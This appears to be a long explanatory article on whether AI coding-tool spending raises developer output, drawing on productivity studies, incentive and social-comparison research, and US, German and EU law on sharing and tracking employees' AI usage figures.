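*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it joins the main program. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold to about 44 a month. If the extra spending produced all the extra pull requests, each extra one cost roughly $45.

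After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimated the gain from AI at 1.46 times by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adopting AI of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The largest comparison, Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026), covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering work, so it benefits when managers worry whether their AI spending pays off. The fifth of developers who spent the least used about $3 of tokens in the quarter and merged 11 pull requests on average. The top fifth spent $1,822 and merged 23. Jellyfish puts the top group's cost at $89.32 per pull request, although dividing its averages gives $79.

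These comparisons differ in scale, but it is possible to convert each one into the output gain that goes with a doubling of spending:

| Source | Who is compared | Spending | Output | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Different engineers | 10 times | 1.3 times | 8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The same engineer in different weeks | 10 times | 1.35 times | 10% |
| He and colleagues | One company, nine months apart | 20 times | 1.7 times | 13% |
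| Jellyfish | Top and bottom fifths of spenders | 600 times | 2.1 times | 8% |

The results agree more closely than one would expect from such different data. They imply steeply falling returns, because each doubling costs twice as much as the one before and is associated with about the same percentage gain.

AI spending can still be worthwhile when returns are falling. The following estimates generously assume that the 8% is a true effect of AI and that an engineer's output is worth their salary. At level 59, the $111,000 base salary comes to about $8,500 every 28 days, so 8% more output is worth about $680. Going from $300 to $600 of AI would easily pay for itself, and going from $600 to $1,200 would barely do so, but the next doubling would cost more than it returned. For an engineer at level 67, on $280,000, spending up to about $2,400 would be worthwhile. The median AI usage figure of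 $300 is well below both limits, and the $28,000 entry is far above them.

That $300 was already high for early 2026, by Jellyfish's estimate. The median developer in its data used about $52 of tokens a month, and only a quarter used more than $227.

### Two studies of Microsoft's engineers

Microsoft researchers have found larger gains, using measures of AI use other than cost. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, studied 16,223 engineers in the company's Cloud and AI organization over 43 weeks of 2025. They counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot in their programming software, and compared weeks when an engineer used Copilot with weeks when the same engineer did not. Pull requests were 21% higher in weeks with 1 to 41 interactions, 39% higher with 42 to 164, and 41% higher with 165 or more, so beyond moderate use, heavier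 use was associated with almost no further increase.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied the more expensive tools that followed, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, during Microsoft's rollout between January and April 2026, before the company withdrew Claude Code. Early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than a statistical model predicted they would have without the tools. The gain kept growing with more frequent use, from 15% in weeks when an engineer used an agent on three days to 50% in weeks with five or more.

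The difference may come from counting days instead of interactions. Someone who takes Thursday and Friday off can't use an agent on five days that week, and will also merge fewer pull requests. Heilman and colleagues also found a larger gain when they counted days (54% for four or more), even after controlling for coding time. Neither measure is a good substitute for dollars. For example, an engineer who uses an agent every day could spend $20 a month or $2,000.

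Everyone who wrote the two studies works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shaped their work. They also found that pull requests rose by 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and by 11% with Claude Code. That result suited Microsoft, which was moving its staff from Claude Code to Copilot CLI. They suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different kinds of work, which would make the comparison unfair to Claude Code.

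### Better engineers, busier weeks and harder jobs

None of these researchers assigned AI budgets at random, so the gains could have other causes. Most obviously, productive engineers may choose to use more AI. At the company with the doubling target, early adopters were nearly two standard deviations ahead of other developers in pull requests before they adopted the tools. Anyone comparing the two groups afterwards would have wrongly attributed that lead to AI.

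Comparing an engineer only with themselves removes lasting differences in skill, but not the effects of a busy week. An engineer with a deadline on Friday will probably write more code and use more AI. Heilman and colleagues therefore compared weeks with similar amounts of coding and browsing time. They also ran the same analysis on Copilot in Word, Excel and other office programs, which should have no direct effect on code. Heavy use of Copilot in those programs was associated with only about 3% more pull requests, so a general burst of energy or enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to explain the 41%, though an easier batch of tasks still could.

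Difficult work can raise AI spending while lowering output. On benchmark coding tasks, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that accuracy was highest at intermediate cost and lower in the most expensive runs, where agents repeatedly opened and changed the same files. Some of those runs were probably expensive because the agent was stuck. An engineer who takes on the worst bug in an old program could spend $600 and make one commit, while a colleague adding features to a new program spends $100 and makes ten. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer codebases but by only 12% in those from before 2022, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

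Commits and pull requests are also poor measures of what a company gets for its money. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of their AI use. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and produced 30% more releases, the versions that users can install. People still have to review and release the code, so writing it faster leaves more waiting for them. The study compares developers before and after they adopted the tools and does not cover their spending, but its results suggest that 8% more commits means less than 8% more finished software.

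Some useful AI work never becomes a commit. JetBrains also surveyed its staff, and in 89% of their evaluations, technical employees reported using coding agents for something besides writing code, such as research, planning or data analysis. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that up to two fifths of tokens did not vary with the week's commits, but could not tell how much of that use was valuable. Employees thought a lot of it was, and reported a median saving of 10 hours a week. Such reports can be badly wrong. In a randomized trial with tools from early 2025, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

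### When an employer rewards only what it can measure

Many of the things an engineer does, such as reviewing code or helping a new colleague, don't show up in a token count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why that matters when the count affects rewards. In a simple version of their model, a worker puts effort *a* into a task the employer can measure and effort *b* into one it cannot. The employer pays a base salary plus a bonus rate α for measured work. The total value to both sides is:

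B(a, b) − C(a + b) − ½rα²σ²

B is the benefit to the employer, and C is the tiredness and lost free time that the effort causes the worker. The last term is the loss from making pay uncertain, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk (r) and the random error in the measurement (σ²). Base salary doesn't appear because it only moves money from the employer to the worker.

Suppose an engineer is content to work 40 hours a week, and working x extra hours in a week costs them $2.50 × x². The engineer can write features or review colleagues' code, and the employer's benefit is $500 × (√feature hours + √review hours). On a fixed salary, the engineer doesn't mind how the hours are split, so the employer asks for 20 hours of each and gets a benefit of $4,472.

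Now the employer adds a bonus of $20 for every hour spent on features. An hour of review is just as tiring and earns no bonus, so the engineer stops reviewing. They also work longer, stopping at 44 hours, when the effort of another hour would outweigh the $20 bonus. The employer's benefit is now $500 × √44, or $3,317. It gets four more hours of work but $1,155 less value, and it owes $880 in bonuses. The example leaves out risk, and including it would only make the bonus look worse.

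Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be best even when an employer can measure one task well. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the incentive for the measured one should be. Their model also allows for measures that workers can change without doing the work the employer wants, such as accounting figures they can manipulate. Token use is an extreme case, because an agent can use up tokens while the engineer is away.

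Microsoft has announced no bonus for using tokens, so the model applies there only to the extent that employees expect some other reward. For the engineer who admitted to tokenmaxxing, the reward was not looking like someone who avoids AI. If enough people worry about the same thing, a displayed number can act as an incentive even without a bonus.

The company with the doubling target offers a partial real-world parallel. It measured merged pull requests but not the quality of reviews. As the number of pull requests grew, each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews made up for much of this decline. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so the thinner reviews may have done little harm. The volume of AI-written code could also have caused the shift even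 without the target.

An alternative is to reward results per dollar of AI, which resembles the "impact per token" that Jay Parikh asked Microsoft employees for in August. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, using a simulation in which one AI model played an employee supervising an AI agent. When the researchers told the simulated employees to keep the agent working, the agent used 21,100 tokens per task on a set of real software faults and fixed 48.8% of them. When they told the employees to get correct results cheaply, the agent used 9,400 tokens per task and fixed 48.2%. But on the hardest faults, the success rate fell from 39.8% to 25.0% because the employees stopped too early. The researchers dictated the employees' behavior, so the simulation can't show how people would respond to such a reward. It does suggest that judging engineers on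 impact per token would give them a reason to avoid hard problems.

### Seeing how much the neighbors use

The pay spreadsheet lets employees see how much AI others have used but attaches no reward to the figure. The closest well-known experiment on this kind of information concerns household electricity. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) left notes on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, with each household's recent use and the neighborhood average, then read the meters again.

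| Household and message | Before (kWh a day) | After (kWh a day) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average, numbers only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Below average, numbers only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Above average, numbers and a sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average, numbers and a happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 (not significant) |

Among households that received only numbers, those with above-average electricity use cut back and those with below-average use increased it. These groups contained 64 above-average and 79 below-average households, so the two average changes nearly cancelled out, leaving a net saving of about 0.05 kWh per household a day. Over the following three weeks, the increase among below-average households persisted, but the saving among above-average households was no longer statistically significant. Adding a hand-drawn happy face stopped the below-average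 households from using more.

If AI use worked the same way, an engineer who used $50 of AI a month and saw a median of $300 would use more, and one who used $3,000 would use less. The effect on Microsoft's bill would depend on whether people changed their use by similar amounts or similar percentages. Schultz and colleagues warned that publishing an average can raise total use when most people are below it, which happens when a few people use far more than the rest. But those few also account for most of the bill. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users consumed 79% of the tokens. If they cut their use by 5.7% and everyone else increased theirs by 8.6%, the percentages in the electricity experiment, total token use would fall by almost 3%.

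The comparison is limited because households pay for their own electricity, while Microsoft pays for the tokens. The researchers also gave every household an accurate average for its neighborhood, whereas a Microsoft employee who reads the spreadsheet sees unchecked numbers from volunteers and has to decide whether to compare their own usage with a salesperson's $134 or a CoreAI engineer's $975.

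### Learning one's rank

A ranking adds competition to the comparison, and two field studies of it found different effects. *Tournaments Without Prizes* (Blanes i Vidal and Nossol, 2011) studied warehouse workers at a German company who were paid by output. When the company began telling them how their pay and productivity compared with their colleagues', productivity rose by about 6.8% and stayed higher, although a high rank earned no prize.

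*Awards Unbundled* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2014) describes an experiment in a national training program for health workers in Zambia. Employer recognition and public visibility improved trainees' performance, but the prospect of learning how they compared with one another made it worse, especially among weaker trainees. The researchers' explanation is that people who expect bad news about their ability try less hard so that a poor result reveals less about them.

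The two settings may explain the difference. The warehouse workers already earned more when they worked faster, and could climb the ranking by doing so. The trainees were learning a new job, where a low rank could look like a lack of talent. Microsoft's employees are in some ways closer to the trainees, because many are still learning to use agents. Someone who finds agents difficult could respond to a low rank by giving up on them.

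Token use is easier to inflate than the measures in either study. A warehouse worker has to complete more work to move up the ranking, which is what the company wants. If a token ranking produced the same 6.8% increase, Microsoft would know only that it was paying for more tokens. DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, argues similarly in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that token leaderboards can undermine the productivity they are supposed to raise.

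### Learning what colleagues earn

The spreadsheet's pay columns probably affect employees more than its AI column does. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), Card, Mas and colleagues told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job, while those above the median became no more satisfied.

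In *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2022) gave some of 2,060 employees at a large Asian bank accurate information about other people's pay. Employees worked about 9.4% fewer hours when they learned that their peers earned 10% more than they had thought, but about 1.5% more hours when they learned the same about their managers, perhaps because they hoped to reach that salary themselves.

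These results apply well to the stock column. An engineer who finds that someone at the same level in another division received three times as much stock has learned something similar to what the bank's employees learned about their peers. The results apply less well to the AI column, because a colleague who used $5,000 of AI did not receive $5,000. That usage could still cause resentment if the colleague had access to better models, or if employees believed that heavy use led to larger awards. Business Insider's analysis of the spreadsheet did not support that belief.

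### Whether a high number looks good

In the electricity experiment, the happy and sad faces showed households whether higher or lower use was better. Microsoft's employees have had conflicting signals about their AI use, with the token leaderboard encouraging high use and the budget targets discouraging it. An engineer with $2,000 in the tracking tool could be proud or worried, depending on which signal their manager took more seriously.

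Colleagues may reasonably see a high number as a sign of skill, since it takes some experience to keep several agents busy with useful work. There is also some evidence that engineers take up tools their colleagues use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that when more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had recently used Copilot CLI, an engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high as when none had. Similar people often work together, so this doesn't prove that they copied one another. The study measured colleagues' use of the tool, not their spending, so a company that wanted to spread good practice could show who used an agent for what and leave out the cost.

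The AI spending figure is a weak guide to output. The JetBrains results imply a correlation of about 0.2 between engineers' token use and their commits, when differences in both are measured in percentages. A guess that the heavier token user of any two engineers also made more commits would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The number is a better guide to habits. At JetBrains, the same engineers tended to be the heaviest users throughout the five weeks. Rankings based on totals for the whole period had an estimated reliability of 0.87 out of 1, while rankings from any two single weeks had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.6. The 28 days in Microsoft's tracking tool are probably long enough to separate habitual heavy users from light ones, if the available models and rules don't change. When a new model arrived at JetBrains during the study, engineers used about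 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in the weeks they used it.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that companies record which task each agent session was for, so they can compare the cost of similar jobs. A coworker could then see that $600 went on a fault nobody else had managed to fix.

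## What the law says about sharing and tracking the figure

Most Microsoft employees in the United States have a legal right to compare their pay. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, a 1935 federal law, protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board enforces the Act. According to its General Counsel's page *Your Right to Discuss Wages*, employees can discuss pay with colleagues, unions, the media and the public. An employer breaks the law if it bans these conversations, or if it punishes, questions or spies on employees because of them. Microsoft therefore couldn't lawfully forbid these employees to enter their salary, raise and bonus in the pay spreadsheet.

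Section 7 covers only "concerted" activity, which means employees act with or on behalf of others, or try to start group action. They must also be seeking mutual aid or protection. In *Centura*, an advice memo from the General Counsel's office, Sophir (2019) applied this test to a human resources employee who said she had only swapped interview dates and job openings with another applicant, and concluded that this was not enough. Several hundred people who pool their pay data so everyone can compare it have a much better claim, even though each person fills in a row alone.

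Plaintiff Magazine's *Using the NLRA to enforce the rights of non-union employees* notes that the Act doesn't protect supervisors. Whether someone is a supervisor depends on their authority over others, such as the power to hire, discipline or reward them, not on their job level. A principal engineer at level 65 with no staff is probably protected, while a level 63 engineer who runs a team may not be. State law gives supervisors some protection. Washington, Microsoft's home state, bars employers from requiring employees to keep their own wages secret, and has no general exception for supervisors.

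### Whether the right extends to AI use

No published ruling appears to deal with an employee's AI spending. The argument for protecting employees who share the figure is that AI use has become a working condition. In 2025 Julia Liuson told managers in Microsoft's developer division to consider AI use in performance reviews, and budgets now affect which models engineers can use. Employees who compare their figures can learn what managers expect and whether they all have access to the same tools. This argument works even if the figure is a business expense and not pay, because Section 7 also covers working conditions.

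The argument against legal protection for sharing the figure is that it is confidential cost data from an internal tool. Enough entries could help a competitor estimate what a division spends on AI. Sophir cites a case in which Flex Frac Logistics fired an accounting employee because it reasonably believed she had disclosed client rates and profit margins. The National Labor Relations Board found the firing lawful, although the company's confidentiality rule was too broad.

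In another case, Northeastern Land Services fired an employee under a clause that made the terms of his own employment, including pay, confidential. The Board found both the clause and the firing unlawful. Chief Judge Lynch (2009) of the First Circuit federal appeals court called the case a "cautionary tale" for employers. An AI usage figure falls between these two cases because it describes the employee's own work but is also a company cost.

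The closest precedent is probably *Texas Instruments Incorporated, Petitioner, v. National Labor Relations Board, Respondent* (Campbell, 1981), another First Circuit ruling. In 1977 someone anonymously mailed a confidential wage survey to employees who were trying to unionize a Texas Instruments plant in Massachusetts. The employees cut off the "Strictly Private" labels and printed parts of the survey in a leaflet to show that unionized companies paid more. The company fired six of them. The Board sided with the employees, but the court sided with the company.

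Campbell relied partly on an earlier Board rule of thumb. Employees can use information they come across "in the normal course of work activity and association", but not their employer's private records. He added that the case would have been different if the employees had gathered the information themselves, could readily access it, or had no reason to think it confidential. Most of these points favor a Microsoft employee who shares their own number:

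| | Texas Instruments survey | An employee's own AI usage figure |
|---|---|---|
| How the employee got it | Anonymous mailing of a restricted report | Microsoft's tracking tool |
| What it describes | Wages at the company and other employers | The employee's own use of AI |
| Who compiled the comparison | The company, for about $10,000 | Employees, one entry at a time |
| Confidentiality label | On every page | Not reported |

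One of the fired employees had told the company she could have collected the same wage figures by calling friends at the other employers. She testified that an interviewer told her she could print whatever she learned that way, but not the results of the company's own calls. The spreadsheet's contributors collected their numbers in much the way she described.

Microsoft's best precedent may be a 1974 Board decision that Campbell discusses, about a switchboard operator at Bell Federal Savings who told a union official how many calls the company's president had received from his attorney. She had learned this in her normal work, but the Board held that the disclosure was unprotected, partly because the information was not openly available to employees in general. Microsoft could similarly argue that showing each person their own cost doesn't make the cost public. But the operator disclosed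 someone else's calls, whereas employees who fill in the AI column report their own activity.

Microsoft's argument that the figure is confidential would be stronger if the tool displayed a confidentiality notice or calculated the figure from Microsoft's internal costs. A figure based on GitHub's published prices would reveal less about what Microsoft pays for models.

An employee who copied colleagues' AI figures from a manager's dashboard would have a much weaker case. HEC (2018), an employers' association, describes an NLRB advice memo about a Kumho Tires employee who shared a document on a team leader's pay. The document came from the team leader's desk, and the memo considered sharing it unprotected because the employee should have known he had no right to it. The Centura memo reached a similar conclusion about an employee whom the company suspected of taking wage data from confidential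 records. Neither memo is a Board ruling.

### Confidentiality rules and company computers

Microsoft might try to keep AI usage figures private through a general rule against sharing data from internal tools. But the NLRB has rejected some broad rules that never mention wages. In a 2014 case involving MCPC, it found the company's ban on spreading "personal or financial information" within the company unlawful, because employees would reasonably think the ban covered their pay.

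The Board's current test for workplace rules comes from its 2023 decision in *Stericycle*. Baisden, Primm and Veneman (2026), in *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent*, explain that the General Counsel must first prove that a rule tends to discourage employees from using their rights. The Board then presumes the rule is unlawful unless the employer shows that it serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule couldn't protect. A ban on sharing any tool data would be hard to defend, because Microsoft could instead ban only disclosure of the prices it has negotiated with suppliers such as Anthropic. Under the older *Boeing* test, the Board weighed a rule's effect on employees against the employer's reasons, with no presumption against the employer.

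The Board may overturn *Stericycle*, as the General Counsel, Crystal Stowe Carey, asked it to do on August 26, 2026. Republicans had gained a 3–1 majority that month, and by tradition the Board needs three votes to overrule a precedent. In *A New NLRB Majority*, the law firm Taft expects reversals case by case over the next 12 to 24 months. The Board does not appear to have overturned *Stericycle* by early December. A reversal would matter more for the AI column than for the pay columns, because an explicit ban on discussing wages was unlawful under *Boeing* too.

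Employees have less protection when they use their employer's technology. The NLRB's *Board Restores Employers' Right to Restrict Use of Email* announced a 2019 ruling that employees have no statutory right to use company email and other IT systems for non-work purposes, though employers must apply their restrictions without discrimination. In October 2026 the Board upheld Tesla's limits on the use of its technology at a New York plant, according to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*. If the pay spreadsheet is on Microsoft's systems, the company may be able to remove it under a general rule against personal use. A rule that applied only to pay discussions would be much harder to justify.

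### Germany's works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behavior or performance, so an employer needs the council's consent to introduce or use one. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

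Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, held in *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022) that a device counts as "intended" for monitoring if it is objectively capable of collecting and recording information about an employee's behavior or performance. The employer's actual purpose is irrelevant. TNW traces this reading back to 1975.

In the 2022 case, a company wanted to run Microsoft's Office 365 for all its sites through one central account, and the works council at a distribution center with about 2,000 employees wanted its own say. The court gave the decision to the general works council, which represents employees across the company's sites, because a central administrator could monitor people at all of them. Both sides accepted that Office 365 was capable of monitoring, but the court still specifically mentioned usage reports, usage analyses and event logs. Microsoft's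 tracking tool is essentially a usage report with prices added.

TNW is right in substance that the tool "would need a works agreement" before Microsoft could introduce it in Germany. The tool records how much AI an identifiable employee used, which a manager could treat as evidence of their behavior or performance. The requirement would apply even if Microsoft said it only wanted to control costs. It would also apply if Microsoft showed the figure only to the employee but an administrator could retrieve it.

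The right applies only where employees have elected a works council, and a conciliation committee's decision can replace the council's consent. Microsoft might not need a new agreement if an existing one on Copilot covered individual cost reports. Agreements on particular software are common enough that the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation linked to German trade unions, has published one on Office 365. TNW does not report that Microsoft has introduced the tracking tool in Germany.

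If Microsoft introduced the tool without the required consent, the works council could go to court to stop its use but might not be able to undo the consequences. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 31/19* (2021) limited this remedy to ending the unlawful situation.

Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, has asked lawmakers to limit co-determination to cases where an employer actually uses data for monitoring. Employers have a reasonable complaint, because almost any modern software keeps records that could reveal something about an employee. But under Bitkom's proposal, employees would have to trust that managers used a cost report only to track costs, or find out later that one had used it in a performance review. The present rule lets the works council negotiate limits on how the company uses the data before the company collects it.

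### European Union rules

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, an AI usage figure linked to an identifiable employee is personal data. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting the figure, such as a legitimate interest in controlling costs. It also has to tell employees why it is collecting the data, and should collect no more than that purpose requires. A company that collected the figures to manage a budget could not simply start using them to set bonuses. Employees can also ask for a copy of their data, so someone without access to the tracking tool could in principle obtain their own figure.

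The Pay Transparency Directive required EU countries to pass national laws by June 7, 2026, and an employee's exact rights depend on those laws. The directive gives workers the right to know their own pay level and the average levels, broken down by sex, for people doing the same work or work of equal value. Employers cannot stop workers from disclosing their pay to enforce equal pay. "Pay" covers salary and anything else, in cash or in kind, that a worker receives from the employer for their job. Tokens used to do the employer's work don't fit that definition well, so the directive probably gives employees no right to compare AI usage figures. But employers must also disclose the criteria they use to set pay, which would include AI use if it affected raises.

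The AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that employers use to decide on promotions or dismissals, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. The employer would have to assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a law now in force has postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Not every AI system used in employment counts as high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

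The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A plain cost meter falls outside the Act because it only multiplies token counts by fixed prices and adds up the results. If Microsoft used a model to analyze the same records and rate each engineer's AI use as productive or wasteful, that system would fall under the Act. It would probably be high-risk if it gave managers the ratings to evaluate staff.

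### Publishing the figure and collecting it

An employee's right to publish an AI usage figure does not limit the employer's power to collect it. American employees can leave the spreadsheet's AI column blank, and the NLRB notes that they have a right not to discuss their wages. But no general federal law stops a private employer from measuring how its staff use software it pays for. Some states require notice, including New York, where employers must tell new employees in writing about electronic monitoring. American employees without a union have no equivalent to a German works council's right to negotiate before the tracking starts.

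German co-determination law restricts the employer but doesn't give individual employees the right to publish company data. A works council could approve a tool on the condition that managers never see individual figures, and employees could still disagree about whether to share theirs with one another.

Microsoft's own records can also make publishing the figure riskier. The company knows everyone's salary, bonus and stock award, so it could probably identify the employees behind many of the spreadsheet's anonymous rows. An exact dollar amount copied from the tracking tool would make a match more certain, especially if the amount is unusually large. There is no evidence that Microsoft has tried to identify employees this way. In the United States, doing so to find out who had shared their pay could be unlawful surveillance under the National Labor Relations Act. Rounding the figure before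 entering it makes a match harder, and the rounded figure is almost as useful to colleagues who only want a rough comparison.
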